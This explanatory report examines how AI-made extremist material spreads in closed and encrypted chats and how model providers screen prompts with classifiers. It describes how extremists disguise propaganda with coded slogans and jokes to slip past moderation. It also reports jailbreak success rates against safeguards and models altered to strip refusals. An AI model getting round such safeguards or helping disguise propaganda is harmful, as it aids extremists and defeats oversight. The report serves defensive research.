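# Detecting misuse of AI models when the output circulates in closed and encrypted groups

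## What closed groups are and what a model provider can see

AI models can write persuasive text and make convincing pictures for almost anyone, and some people use them to defraud, harass, spread propaganda or prepare violence. The companies that run the models try to detect such misuse, mostly by looking at what users ask for and what the models return. Detection gets much harder once a user copies the output into a private chat, because the model provider usually cannot see it there and the company that runs the chat service may be unable to read it. Extremist movements use such chats alongside public channels, and their material is a demanding test of the available detection methods.

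A *model provider* is a company that runs an AI model and lets people use it through an app or a programming interface (a connection that other software uses to send requests to the model). A *hosted model* runs on the provider's own computers, so the provider can process and log each request. An *open-weight model* is one whose parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, people can download and run on their own machines, where the developer cannot see or log their requests. A company that runs an open-weight model for customers is also a model provider and can still log their requests.

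*Downstream misuse* is harmful use of an AI output after it has left the provider's service. The original request may have looked harmful, or it may have looked ordinary and the harm came from where somebody posted the output and what they wrote around it. *Mobilisation* is the step from holding or sharing extremist views to preparing or joining in violence. Sharing an AI-generated propaganda poster is downstream misuse but weak evidence of mobilisation, so a method that finds posters well may still miss the few people planning violence.

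### Closed and encrypted are different things

A *closed group* is an online group that outsiders cannot search or read without an invitation, whether or not it is encrypted. End-to-end encryption prevents the company carrying the messages from reading them, but it does not control who can join. A small invite-only server on Discord, a chat service popular with gamers, is closed, yet Discord can read its text. If a member of a group on the messaging app Signal posts the joining link on a public website and the group does not require approval, strangers can join, though Signal still cannot read the messages.

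Telegram, WhatsApp and Facebook all mix private messaging with something close to publishing, and regulators also struggle to separate the two. The Dutch Authority for Consumers and Markets therefore commissioned ILP Lab's *Group Chats, Public Platforms?* (2025) to work out when group-based services count as online platforms under the EU's Digital Services Act.

*End-to-end encryption* lets only the sender's and recipients' devices read a message. The company that carries it can't, because the keys that unlock messages exist only on users' devices, as the cryptographer Matthew Green explains in Cryptography Engineering's *WhatsApp Encryption, a Lawsuit, and a Lot of Noise*. The sender's app scrambles the message on the phone and sends it to the company's servers, which may hold it for a while. Signal, for example, queues messages for phones that are switched off, according to policy wording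 reproduced by ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms. The recipient's phone then collects the message and unscrambles it.

Most other services also encrypt messages, but only between the phone and the server. The server decrypts each message and encrypts it again before sending it on. This protects users from someone tapping the network, but the company can still read the messages.

End-to-end encryption has two limits that matter for detection. First, it does not necessarily hide *metadata*, meaning information about a message or account, such as who belongs to which group, when a user was last online and from what internet address. Second, it does not protect messages from the people in the chat, who each have a readable copy and can forward it, photograph it or show it to the police. Telegram tries to alert users to screenshots in its most secret chats, but it tells them that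 the alerts can fail and that nobody can stop a person from photographing a screen.

### What four messaging services can see

The table compares the main kinds of space on Signal, WhatsApp, Telegram and Discord.

| Space | Can the service read the content? | What else the service holds | Who can join |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal group | No | Account-creation and last-connection times | People whom members invite, or who have the group link; at most 1,000 |
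| WhatsApp group | No | Members' phone numbers; the group's name, description and picture | People whom members add, or who have an invite link |
| Telegram public channel | Yes, and so can the public | Account data, including internet addresses | Anyone, without limit |
| Telegram private group | Technically yes | Membership and account data | People whom members add, or who have an invite link; at most 200,000 |
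| Telegram secret chat | No | Account data | Two people |
| Discord invite-only server | Text and files yes, calls no | Servers joined, internet addresses, activity logs | People with a valid invite link |

Signal holds the least information. According to Signal's *Group chats* and *Link Up with Group Links*, the service has no record of group memberships, titles or pictures, and the company cannot see the links used to join groups. An investigator who already had a suspect's number therefore could not learn from Signal which groups the suspect was in. In March 2026 Signal published its answer to a US grand jury subpoena about 37 phone numbers (Signal, 2026). The subpoena asked only when each account was created and last connected. Seven of the accounts did not exist, Signal had nothing for the relevant period on another 24, and it handed over what it had on the remaining six. Signal's *Government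 Requests* lists a later subpoena from the same court under November 2026.

WhatsApp encrypts messages with the same protocol as Signal but knows far more about its groups than Signal does. It needs members' phone numbers to deliver messages, and it also sees each group's name, description and picture, which it uses to ban groups it suspects of abuse such as sharing child sexual abuse material. It keeps no general log of who messages whom, but it can see this for particular users once it has identified a problem, and it sometimes receives legal orders for the information. According to the *How to* guide to the app from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, WhatsApp also shares phone numbers, usage logs, internet addresses and device identifiers with its parent company, Meta. If a group member calls up Meta's own AI assistant inside the chat, Meta is both the carrier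 and the model provider. It receives whatever members send to the assistant but still cannot read the rest of the conversation.

Telegram groups are not end-to-end encrypted, although people often describe Telegram simply as an encrypted app. In text messaging, only its secret chats use end-to-end encryption, and a secret chat is limited to two people. Groups of any size are "cloud chats", which Telegram stores on its servers so that members can open them from several devices. Telegram splits the decryption keys among data centres in different jurisdictions and says that several courts would therefore have to order disclosure. This slows legal access, but Telegram can still access the messages itself, and it tells users that secret chats are the ones that don't require them to trust the company.

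Telegram's *User guidance for the EU Digital Services Act* describes AI-driven and manual moderation of public content and the processing of user reports. In an FAQ answer about copyright, Telegram says that private groups are private among their participants and that it does not process requests about them. By September, Telegram had reported blocking nearly 25 million groups and channels in 2026, of which 173,437 (about 0.7%) were terrorism-related. These totals do not separate public from private spaces, so they do not show how much Telegram moderates closed groups.

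Telegram's metadata is more accessible than its messages. The company maintains in the FAQ that it has never disclosed a single byte of user messages to third parties. But Schneider (2024), in *Telegram expands cooperation with authorities beyond the scope of terrorism*, documented a change of policy under which it may give the authorities the phone number and internet address of a criminal suspect after a valid judicial order. It may keep internet addresses, device identifiers and username changes for up to 12 months, according to ConductAtlas' *Security Metadata Retention (12 Months)*. The company also computes which people each user messages most, in order to suggest contacts, a clause that appears in Too Long Didn't Read's *Privacy Policy* (2026), a comparison of two versions of Telegram's policy. (The same comparison is a reason to read the FAQ with care. Telegram still denies there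 that it uses personal data to target advertising, although since August 2026 its policy has allowed targeting by approximate location and by the channels a user follows.)

New Discord servers are invite-only by default, though owners can also screen applicants or, if the server meets certain conditions, list it publicly. The company can read what members write. It stores messages, logs the servers that users join, and reserves the right to scan attachments and other content for illegal or harmful activity (Discord, 2025). Since March 2026 it has encrypted all voice and video calls end to end, except in "stage" channels meant for large audiences, but it has no current plans to do the same for text. Detection by Discord therefore depends mainly on what the company chooses to scan and how long the evidence lasts. When a user deletes a message, Discord generally deletes it from its own systems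 too, unless the law requires it to keep a copy. If a user is flagged for breaking its rules, Discord may keep their email address and phone number for up to two years.

### Four places where someone could notice

In an invented example, a member of a 40-person closed group asks a hosted model for a poster, then for a short text to go with it, and posts both in the group. Another member forwards them to other chats. Some days later, a screenshot of the poster reaches an analyst who studies extremist propaganda.

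Someone could notice the misuse at four points:

- **The request to the model.** The model provider controls this point alone. It has the two prompts, the two outputs and the account behind them, and it has them before any group member has seen anything. It does not know that the group exists. It may not even know that anyone posted the poster. Had the member used an open-weight model at home, nobody would have this view.
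- **A mark in the output.** A provider can attach a signed record of origin to the poster, or hide a statistical signal in the picture or the text. The provider decides whether to add a mark, but after that the mark is useful only if it survives the journey and if somebody with the right detector thinks to check.
- **The device or platform that carries it.** Here control lies with the messaging service and, to a degree, with the companies that make phones and their operating systems. Discord could scan the poster as it arrives on its servers. Signal and WhatsApp could check it only on members' own phones, which WhatsApp opposes.
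- **The moment something leaves the group.** No company controls this point. It depends on the member who forwards the poster, on whoever takes the screenshot, and on the analyst's willingness to pass it on.

Each of these parties lacks information that another has. The provider can connect the poster to an account but not to a group. Discord could connect it to a group but would not normally know whether a model made it, or which one. The analyst sees that people are using the poster as propaganda, and perhaps some of the conversation around it. But the analyst has a picture of a screen instead of the original file, doesn't know the account name at the provider, and, even if they suspect AI, has several providers to ask. Fully explaining what happened requires at least two of these parties to share what they have, and in most cases they have no routine way to do so.

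The four points also occur at different times. A provider can refuse to make the poster only when it is requested. The analyst's report comes after the group has seen the poster and copies have gone elsewhere, though it may still help the provider find the account and check its owner's other requests.

### Why small audiences are hard to watch

Even if our 40 people use a Discord server, where the company can read every word, the poster could easily go unnoticed, because the audience for such material is spread across many small groups (*fragmentation*) and no single group produces much of a signal.

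To illustrate the effect on reporting, suppose one viewer in 10,000 reports a given piece of propaganda. A public post that 100,000 people see would get about ten reports, all about the same item, and moderators would probably look at it. If the same 100,000 people were split into 2,500 closed groups of 40, there would still be about ten reports, but each would be about a different group, and about 2,490 groups would produce none. The real rate in closed groups is probably lower, since whoever sends the invitations can choose people who are unlikely to object.

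Popularity doesn't help detect misuse in closed groups either. Posts in a Telegram channel carry a view counter that includes forwarded copies, so both outsiders and the company can see when a post is spreading fast. A poster in a 40-person group has at most 40 direct viewers. If a member forwards it to five similar groups, it reaches five more small audiences. Automated checks on behaviour are designed to catch a different pattern. WhatsApp's example of a suspicious account is one that sends 1,000 messages a minute, while the person who shared our poster sent two messages.

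Companies also tend to watch small spaces less closely, partly on purpose. In an undated post, Discord promised the most privacy in small servers for friends, where it said it would respond to user reports and scan for malware, spam and child sexual abuse material. It applied broader automated checks to servers with more than 200 members whose administrators had opted into its "community" category. Discord's current privacy policy allows wider scanning and mentions no such threshold, so its practice may have changed. The older approach seems reasonable on privacy grounds, but it would have left a group of 40 depending almost entirely on its own members to report misuse.

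The police face a similar obstacle. Discord says the vast majority of its servers are small and invite-only, and it requires investigators who want user data to name a specific account, server or message (Discord, 2025). Investigators can name one only after someone has told them about it.

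## How AI-made extremist material circulates in closed groups

Researchers who study extremist movements, much like the police, can read only public channels and groups that let strangers in, so nearly all the evidence on AI-made propaganda comes from there. Supporters of very different movements use the same consumer tools there, and much of what they make looks like a joke or harmless decoration. This material moves easily between chat services and mainstream platforms. Nobody knows how much of it circulates in truly private chats.

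### The first collections

In 2023 Tech Against Terrorism, an organisation that helps online platforms deal with terrorist content, examined 5,000 AI-generated items that people had shared in terrorist and violent extremist spaces. According to its *Terrorist Use of Generative AI*, these were a fraction of what existed online, and extremists were mainly using AI to speed up work that people already did. The organisation also warned that extremists could in future turn one propaganda video into thousands of variants that platforms' databases of known material would fail to recognise.

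In the book chapter *Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Baele reviews early cases, including several that Tech Against Terrorism documented in 2023. Far-right Telegram channels circulated fake neo-Nazi images, al-Qaeda put out fake posters, and Islamic State supporters used AI to transcribe and translate Arabic statements. Baele judged that extremist use of AI was still "sporadic and disjointed" and that no group had built it into a coherent strategy.

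The Global Network on Extremism and Technology (GNET) has published short studies of the practice on Telegram. GNET (2024) described far-right channels devoted to AI-generated memes and propaganda, with several thousand subscribers and thousands of images. For GNET (2025), researchers found 38 public white-supremacist channels by snowball sampling, starting from a few known channels and working outwards to others. They also confirmed that each channel contained posts related to generative AI. Because every channel in the sample had such posts, the study can show which uses of AI were popular in these channels, but not how many white-supremacist channels use AI.

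### The same tools in different movements

In autumn 2026, Stuart Macdonald and Allysa Czerwinsky published a broader comparison, *Artificial Intelligence, Violent Extremism and Nihilistic Violence*, with the VOX-Pol Institute and the Christchurch Call Foundation, which both work on online extremism. It covers four categories of actor, which VOX-Pol's *Upcoming Webinar* (2026) lists as Salafi-jihadists; the violent extreme right; incels and violent misogynists; and networks associated with nihilistic violence. (Incels are men who define themselves by their lack of sexual relationships and often blame women for it.) People in all four categories used AI to make and edit pictures and videos, but for different purposes.

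Macdonald and Czerwinsky report in VOX-Pol's *Responding to AI Misuse by Violent Extremist and Nihilistic Actors* (2026) that Salafi-jihadist material mostly left out gore, which could trigger moderation, and human faces, which Salafi Islam forbids people to depict. It favoured lions, lion cubs, horses, masked fighters and people at prayer. Many of these images echoed well-known phrases from official Islamic State propaganda, and supporters usually added *nasheeds* (religious chants) or other cues so that followers would read them correctly. Some users hid a leader's likeness inside an apparently innocent picture.

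Extreme-right users were much less reluctant to show faces. They made lifelike images of ideologues, blended Christian and Nazi symbols, and turned Holocaust denial into memes. They also showed mass killers in cute or silly scenes, such as dancing, DJing or watching sport, and usually added the number of people each had murdered. Some of these images drew many thousands of engagements on platforms such as TikTok.

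Crude AI memes were widespread in the nihilistic networks too. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a research organisation, distinguishes these networks from supremacist movements because their members promote violence out of hatred for humanity or to gain status with one another. The best-defined examples are 764, a network involved in sexual extortion, and the True Crime Community, whose members are fans of mass killers. GNET wrote in a later piece that a shared aesthetic holds such networks together far more than belief does, so a moderator who looks for an ideology may find nothing to act on.

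A single consumer tool can serve several of these groups. Viggle AI animates a still picture, for example by making the person in it dance. A GNET study of its use in extreme-right, True Crime Community and Salafi-jihadist circles found that the most common subjects were school shooters (GNET, 2026). Commenters asked for particular killers, and some makers apparently produced the videos on request. The provider of such a tool has a better chance than most of detecting this misuse because someone must upload the killer's picture, although the dance itself doesn't indicate extremist use.

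Misogynist use of AI can target a person more than an audience. *Innovation in AI-Enabled Harms* (Neves, 2026) describes users of 4chan, an anonymous message board, who take requests for sexual images of people who have not consented. These users are not necessarily incels, but images of this kind can cause harm even if they never spread beyond a group of ten people.

### Slop Jihad

Many younger jihadist supporters no longer follow the rule against showing faces. For ISD's *Generation ‘Slop Jihad’* (2026), researchers spent six months following what they call Slop Jihad, low-quality content that supporters make partly or wholly with AI to promote jihadist groups, ideologues and attackers. They searched for attackers' names and related hashtags, and tracked what TikTok recommended to their research accounts. After they watched five such videos, TikTok began to recommend more.

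They found 150 videos from 71 TikTok accounts, with more than 5.4 million views in total, and only limited material on Instagram and Facebook. The videos averaged about 36,000 views each, but one of two mass killers sitting together in a football crowd had 187,000, while a cartoon remake of an Islamic State execution video had 3,970. The crowd scenes came from a template that ordinary fans had used during the World Cup to put themselves in the stands.

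ISD divided the makers into three groups. "Purists" support Islamic State, al-Qaeda or similar groups and remake official propaganda as cartoons, partly so that other extremist communities will share it. The second group, which calls itself Total Christian Death, is a branch of the True Crime Community. It celebrates jihadist attackers to taunt Christians, supposedly in revenge for attacks on Muslims. The remaining makers have no fixed ideology and want attention. All three groups watch and reshare one another's videos.

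This overlap makes the videos a poor guide to who might become violent. A committed Islamic State supporter and a teenager trying to shock people could use the same template and the same bomber's face. ISD's researchers told the two apart partly by their usernames, profile pictures and biographies on TikTok. The company that ran the video tool would see none of these, and a screenshot from a closed group could easily leave them out.

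### Why jokes and symbols get past moderation

In the second part of their article, Czerwinsky and Macdonald (2026) argue that much AI-made extremist content falls below the thresholds at which platforms and regulators act. Those thresholds tend to focus on obvious names, slogans and prompts, or on a short list of harms such as weapons, attack planning, direct incitement and explicit propaganda. A lion with a chant behind it, for example, meets none of them. According to RAi UK's *A Collaborative Approach to Assessing the Challenges of AI-Driven Harms*, Czerwinsky had led a project on the subject from January to March 2026 that examined real cases of extremist images and existing AI moderation tools.

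An example from August 2026 shows how much context matters. GNET (2026) described cartoon videos in which a "Carrot Khalifah" addresses an army of vegetables and promises that the Carrot State will rise again, an Islamic State slogan with one word changed. Another video copied the opening of an official Islamic State production. Both carried hashtags that Islamic State supporters normally use to spread propaganda on TikTok. Without the hashtags, a viewer who did not know the slogan would see a silly cartoon. A model provider is in roughly that position, since users usually add hashtags and captions after generating a video.

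However, "below the threshold" covers two different problems. The first is material that breaks no rule. ICT's *From Memes to Mainstream* calls this borderline content, meaning posts that platforms allow even though they carry an extremist ideology. *The Use of AI by Extremist Actors on Social Media* (2026), by the German organisation Violence Prevention Network, describes three Instagram accounts from the organisation's monitoring in the second quarter of the year. All three used images that the organisation presumed to be AI-made. A far-right account with 24,000 followers showed proud blond families and threatening migrants, an Islamist account with just over 1,600 followers showed heroic resistance to the German state, and a conspiracist account with more than 410,000 followers explained in comic style how aircraft supposedly poison the population. A platform could reasonably leave many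 such pictures up, and a provider could reasonably agree to make them.

Other material breaks the rules but doesn't look as if it does. Slop Jihad seems to be an example, since a video that celebrates a suicide bomber is hard to defend under any platform's terrorism policy. Of the 71 accounts that ISD identified, 42 were still active on 2 September 2026, and all were gone by 8 September, the day ISD published. If TikTok removed them under its existing rules, better rules would not have helped much, because somebody still had to recognise the faces.

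Blocking everything that resembles the extremist versions would be a mistake, because most people who ask for a lion, a dancing figure or a talking carrot have no connection with extremism. ISD's research accounts also received plenty of harmless AI videos. Czerwinsky and Macdonald instead recommend that developers test their models separately for each kind of extremist actor, with help from specialists. This seems right when the request contains something distinctive, such as an attacker's face or an altered slogan, but it will help less with requests for an ordinary lion.

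### Sharing skills as well as pictures

People in closed and semi-closed groups also share knowledge of how to use AI. In June 2026, Neves, a team lead at Moonshot, a company that monitors extremism, reported that Salafi-jihadist Telegram channels devoted to studying and teaching AI had appeared. The channels publish lessons in instalments on subjects such as encryption and data safety. Islamic State supporters on Rocket.Chat, chat software that a group can run on its own server, discussed "dark" language models (models built or altered for criminal use) and asked one another for advice on them.

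Some of this cooperation affects what a provider can see. Neves found members of the sovereign citizen movement, who deny that the law applies to them, exchanging prompts and links to their chatbot conversations and splitting the cost of ChatGPT subscriptions. If several people share an account, its history mixes their requests. And if one person works out a prompt and others in the group copy it, the provider sees similar requests from accounts with no visible connection.

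Sellers have also used Telegram channels linked to nihilistic networks to advertise AI tools for harassment, extortion and exposing people's private details, Neves found. Some offered giveaways and free access. The sellers were active in both cybercrime and extremist circles, though Neves still considers extremists well behind cybercriminals in their use of AI. These analysts' observations cover particular channels and don't show how many people took up the lessons or bought the tools, but they do make Baele's description of extremist use as disjointed look somewhat dated.

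### Between closed groups and open platforms

Propaganda often passes through both messaging services and mainstream platforms. On the 25th anniversary of the September 11 attacks, accounts that support al-Qaeda posted clips from a newly released video and used AI-generated versions of Ayman al-Zawahiri, the group's dead leader. ISD's *25 years after 9/11, al-Qaeda remains perennially online* (2026) describes how supporters had been preparing content and organising on messaging services all year. An analyst who watched only the mainstream platforms would have seen the posts in September but little of the preparation.

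Material on the open web also leads people into closed groups. *Mapping Digital Jihad*, a study of al-Qaeda's presence on the open web in the second half of 2023, found that the organisation preferred Rocket.Chat as its main communication channel but also had an extensive network of websites, message boards and blogs that anyone could find. These connected to file-sharing services and to channels on encrypted apps. Groups that want recruits have to keep some of these routes public, and researchers use them too.

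Far-right memes have spread in a less organized way. ADL's *Propaganda for Fun* describes 4chan threads in which participants answered a call for memes with dozens of new AI images, while similar images appeared on X, Instagram, TikTok and Telegram. In early 2024 extremists began to put such images on printed propaganda. The far-right account that the Violence Prevention Network monitored also has a shop that sells its pictures as stickers.

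AI probably helps material leave closed circles because it makes a mainstream style easy to copy. In 2024 a researcher told the news site Context that he worried about extremists blending content from their own silos into popular culture, and he had already tracked videos of well-known cartoon characters singing Islamic State anthems. The SpongeBob videos and football crowds that ISD found two years later fit that worry. No one has shown how often files start in closed groups. Most studies record where the researcher found an item, but a TikTok video may have come from a private chat, another TikTok account or directly from the AI tool.

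### What happens after removals

When a platform removes extremist channels, the people who run them often rebuild elsewhere. In 2019 Telegram and the European Union's Internet Referral Unit removed more than 250 channels associated with Islamic State. Supporters of Islamic State and al-Qaeda then spread to many smaller services, including Rocket.Chat and TamTam, a Russian messaging app that closely resembles Telegram. Some Islamic State supporters warned that TamTam was Russian malware.

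*TamTam* (2023) describes a later migration that also involved the far right. By July 2022, when Telegram was taking down their channels every week, administrators of large extreme-right Telegram channels had begun making backup copies on TamTam. By mid-November they were promoting TamTam as the movement's next platform, and dozens of links to it were circulating on Telegram. From December 2022 to February 2023, the researchers collected 1,016 posts from nine extremist channels on TamTam, seven of them extreme-right and two jihadist. These posts had nearly 3.4 million views. The study did not concern AI, but it documents a migration in unusual detail, and the backups show that a network can be ready to move before its old channel disappears.

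Groups under pressure do not always need to move to another service. After the German interior ministry banned the Islamist group Muslim Interaktiv in November 2025, many groups active online renamed their official channels and deleted their old posts but kept their followers, according to the Violence Prevention Network. ISD's *Coordinating Through Chaos* (2026) similarly found that Islamic State's networks persisted despite pressure from platforms, regulators and the police, while supporters experimented with AI newscasts and with videos that showed dead ideologues as if they were alive.

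Removals are still useful because they take up administrators' time and may lose them part of their audience, though the *TamTam* study measured neither effect. For detection, the main drawback is that analysts lose a channel they had been reading and may not find its replacement, especially if it is closed. This affects model providers less, because a user who moves from Telegram to TamTam may keep the same account with the company whose model they use to make images. A Telegram ban does not affect that account unless somebody tells the provider about it.

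### What the samples leave out

The studies above rely on searches, on links from one channel to another, or on a platform's recommendations. None of these methods would find an invite-only group whose members never post its link in public. The *TamTam* researchers also chose not to join any channel, group or chat. They worried about staff safety and consent, and noted that if every researcher joined under a false name, there would seem to be more genuine extremists than there are. ISD's researchers on TikTok also only watched. These are good reasons not to join, but staying out leaves closed groups out of the data.

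A study of a partly private community may still draw its evidence from the public part. Graphika's *Close to the Edge* examines a subculture that spans niche forums, private chats and mainstream platforms, but most of the content its analysts observed was on TikTok and X. CyberWell's *AI-Generated Antisemitism* reports 307 items that researchers confirmed as antisemitic and AI-made, all posted on major social media platforms between January 2025 and February 2026. The 883 posts sampled in ISD's *The use of generative AI by the German Far Right* (2025), including 102 AI-generated music videos, were also shared openly. These totals cannot be used to estimate how much material circulates in closed groups, because nobody knows what fraction of the whole they represent.

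The missing material may also differ in kind from the public samples. On TikTok, moderation removes some explicit posts and encourages users to disguise others, so the posts researchers find there will lean towards symbols and jokes. People in an encrypted group have less reason to disguise what they share. They might share more brutal AI images, or they might not use AI at all because they can share original execution videos. Researchers can't tell from the public samples which is more common.

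Researchers also have to rely largely on visible signs to recognise AI content, which biases their findings towards crude or obviously absurd pictures, such as a dead terrorist at a football match, and away from realistic ones. The Violence Prevention Network could only presume that the images it examined were AI-made. Most of the studies concern pictures, video or music, and an AI-written chat message need not look any different from one that a person typed.

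To measure prevalence, researchers would need a sample that does not depend on what groups make public. One approach is data donation, in which volunteers hand over their chats, for example from WhatsApp, and researchers count how much of the material is AI-made. This could give a reasonable estimate for ordinary users. It is less promising for extremist groups, because members would be giving researchers evidence about themselves and about others who had not agreed, and those willing would probably be the least committed.

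Platforms could also publish more information. Participants at an April 2026 meeting on AI and extremist content complained about the limited transparency available to governments and researchers, according to Wilton Park's *Artificial intelligence, online platforms and extremist content* (2026). Discord and Telegram, unlike Signal, could in principle count suspected AI-made propaganda in their closed groups.

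## Screening prompts and outputs with classifiers

A model provider can't see inside a closed group any better than a researcher can, but it can check a request, such as the one for the poster in the invented example, before the group sees the result. Large providers handle too many requests for people to read, so they rely on *classifiers*, programs that score how likely a prompt, output or account is to break a rule. Classifiers can work well on requests that are dangerous whoever makes them, such as requests for help building a weapon, but they are much less useful for material that becomes extremist propaganda only when somebody posts it.

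Classifiers are separate from a model's own training to refuse harmful requests. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) describes how developers combine the two with monitoring after release, so that one safeguard may catch what another misses. A refusal stops one answer, but the provider learns of the attempt only if it also logs and scores the request. A classifier may flag a request even when the model answered it in full.

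### From a single request to a decision

Providers' systems differ, but a typical one starts with a small classifier that scores every prompt and every output. Because it runs on all the traffic, it has to use little compute. The score might be a number between 0 and 1, and anything above a threshold the provider sets goes on to a closer check. Scoring prompts and outputs separately is useful because either can look harmless alone. A user can simply ask the model to continue, which doesn't show what comes next, or describe a mass killer's appearance without giving the name.

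A stronger model that takes more compute then checks whatever the first classifier flagged, usually with more of the conversation as context. OpenAI's 2025 system card for GPT-5, a safety document published with the model, describes such an arrangement for biological weapons. A fast classifier flags content about biology, and a reasoning model then checks whether it falls into a dangerous category. Because most questions about biology are harmless, the fast classifier is bound to flag a lot of innocent material, which the slower model has to clear.

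The provider can also add up scores over a conversation or an account if it keeps some record of earlier requests. A question about a past attack is ordinary on its own, but it looks different coming from a user who has spent a week asking for poems in praise of the attacker. Adding up scores also helps against attackers who keep trying. According to Bengio and colleagues, attackers who get ten tries can still get specially crafted inputs past a model's safeguards about half the time. If a provider judges each request separately, the failed tries don't count against the attacker, even though they may be the clearest evidence in the account's history of what the user wanted.

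Finally, the provider acts on the result. It can block the answer automatically, since a mistaken block usually only annoys a legitimate user. Wrongly suspending an account does more damage, and wrongly reporting someone to the police does far more, so there is a stronger case for having a person read the conversation before either.

### What providers have published

A classifier's *sensitivity* is the share of harmful items that it flags, and its *false-positive rate* is the share of harmless items that it flags. A false refusal occurs when a false positive makes the service turn down a legitimate request.

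*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a paper from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes classifiers that guard mainly against help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic's researchers wrote a list of permitted and forbidden content, had a language model generate examples of both, and used the examples to train one classifier for prompts and another for outputs. They tested the system with 10,000 machine-generated jailbreaks, meaning prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards. The classifiers reduced the share of jailbreaks that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%. They also raised the refusal rate on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%.

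Anthropic's later version, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), checks all traffic with a classifier that uses very little compute and passes only suspicious exchanges to a larger one. It refused 0.05% of production traffic, or 500 requests per million, compared with about 3,800 additional refusals per million under the earlier system. The false-refusal problem therefore seems to have become much smaller, at least for this subject.

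I would not carry these rates over to extremist propaganda, where it is much harder to write down what is forbidden.

The share of test jailbreaks that a system blocks is not the same as its sensitivity in real use. A provider can estimate its false-positive rate by checking how many requests in a flagged sample were innocent. To measure sensitivity, it would also have to know about the harmful requests it missed, and when the output goes to a closed group, often nobody will report them.

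### Why most flags can be wrong

Even a very accurate classifier produces mostly false alarms if the thing it looks for is rare enough. Let *p* be the share of accounts that are dangerous, *s* the sensitivity and *f* the false-positive rate. Then:

share of flags that are correct = (*p* × *s*) / (*p* × *s* + (1 − *p*) × *f*)

The top line counts the dangerous accounts that the classifier flags, and the bottom line counts everything it flags.

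Suppose that 10 of a provider's 1,000,000 accounts are dangerous, and that a classifier has 90% sensitivity and a false-positive rate of 0.1%. It flags nine of the ten dangerous accounts. It also flags 0.1% of the other 999,990, or about 1,000 people who have done nothing wrong. Fewer than 1% of the flags are correct. Now suppose that the provider runs a second, independent check on the flagged accounts, with 90% sensitivity and a 1% false-positive rate:

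| Stage | Dangerous accounts still flagged | Harmless accounts still flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| First classifier | 9 | About 1,000 | 0.9% |
| Second check | About 8 | About 10 | About 45% |

The second check makes the system far more practical because it leaves reviewers with 18 accounts, few enough to read carefully, instead of 1,009. However, the system now misses about two of the ten dangerous accounts instead of one.

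The improvement depends heavily on the two stages making independent errors. In practice both may wrongly flag the same people, such as a history teacher who asks for examples of Nazi posters or a novelist with a violent narrator. If the second check wrongly kept 20% of the harmless accounts it received, about 200 would remain alongside the eight dangerous ones, and only about 4% of the flags would be correct. Two models trained on similar examples are likely to share some mistakes, so a provider should measure the error rate of the whole system rather than multiply the rates of its stages.

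A low false-positive rate per request can also become a high rate per account. Someone who sends 1,000 harmless requests to a service with a 0.1% false-positive rate per request has about a 63% chance of at least one false flag, if the errors are independent. A provider that treated every flagged account as suspicious would therefore suspect most of its heaviest users. Even combining several weak signals can leave a low probability that an account is dangerous. Five independent signals, each three times as common among dangerous accounts as among harmless ones, together multiply the odds by 243. If only one account in 100,000 is dangerous to begin with, an account with all five signals still has only about a 1 in 400 chance of being dangerous.

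A much larger share of the classifier's flags would be correct if the provider had a good lead. If someone gave it a list of 40 accounts, four of them dangerous, the first classifier alone would flag three or four of the dangerous accounts and probably none of the harmless ones. On average, about 99% of its flags would be correct. The real figure would be lower, because the harmless members of an extremist group probably write more like the dangerous ones than ordinary users do. A tip from inside a closed group could therefore improve accuracy more than a substantially better classifier would. Without a tip, the provider has to search all million accounts, since it doesn't know which of its users belong to the group.

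### What is missing at the source

Dangerous accounts may look the same as harmless ones when the material is meant for a closed group. Two users who send identical prompts from similar accounts will get similar classifier scores, so the provider will tend to flag both or neither, whatever threshold it picks. A larger model or more training data can't fix this if the users differ only in where they intend to post the result.

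Coded symbols are the easiest case to address, because specialists can often explain them. A provider that knows the Islamic State slogan behind the "Carrot State" videos can add the altered version to its classifier's training examples. But it has to learn of the slogan first, and supporters can replace "carrot" with another word. Czerwinsky and Macdonald want developers to publish information about their testing in transparency reports and system cards, in addition to running the separate tests for each kind of extremist actor mentioned earlier. Publication would at least let outsiders see which movements a developer had considered. Neither step would stop classifiers from wrongly flagging people who use runes and lions innocently.

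Classifiers can block legitimate satire and miss propaganda presented as satire. A comedian who wants to ridicule a dictator and an admirer who wants to make him seem lovable could both ask for a video of him dancing. The caption and replies would make the difference obvious to anyone in the chat, but the provider has neither. A satirist imitating a propagandist may also write much cruder slogans than a real propagandist would, and so get a higher score from the classifier. But if the provider allows everything labeled as a joke, it will also allow propaganda from the movements described in the previous section, which often takes the form of jokes.

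A request to translate a text does not show what the user thinks of it. Islamic State supporters have used AI to translate the group's official statements, but journalists, academics, moderators and police analysts need translations of the same statements. A classifier may correctly recognise the text as terrorist propaganda every time and still provide no evidence about who is a supporter, because the user has added only the name of a language. The account's history may help, for instance if the user also asks for the translation in a style suited to recruits, but a supporter who only needs a plain translation has no reason to do that.

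Some requests contain nothing objectionable. In the poster example, the group member might ask for a lion on a mountain at dawn and then for three sentences telling young men that their brothers are waiting for them. A gym, a football club or a church could make the same requests. The harm arises when the member combines the image and the text and posts them under a link to an attacker's manifesto. The provider may not receive both requests. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* notes that the people behind threats typically combine AI with websites and social media accounts, and may use different AI models at different points in their work.

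A low classifier score on a picture or a short text is weak evidence that it will be used harmlessly. A high score is more informative when the request contains something specific, such as instructions for violence or praise for a named attacker.

### The CT-AI Benchmark

Providers could try to fill the gap by asking users why they want something, and many users offer a reason unprompted, but anyone can type a respectable-sounding reason. Tech Against Terrorism measured how much difference a stated reason makes in its Counter-Terrorism AI (CT-AI) Benchmark, launched at the United Nations in New York on 1 July 2026.

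Tech Against Terrorism's *AI Terrorism Blind Spot* (2026) reports results for 27 models and almost 2,500 prompts based on real terrorist uses of AI. Each prompt was a single question in English with no follow-up. The prompts covered 26 of about 150 kinds of misuse the organisation has catalogued. In *Guardrails Under Test* (2026), its director, Hadley, adds that 23 of the models were open-weight and the other four were available only through their developers. Third parties had altered two of the open-weight models to remove their tendency to refuse.

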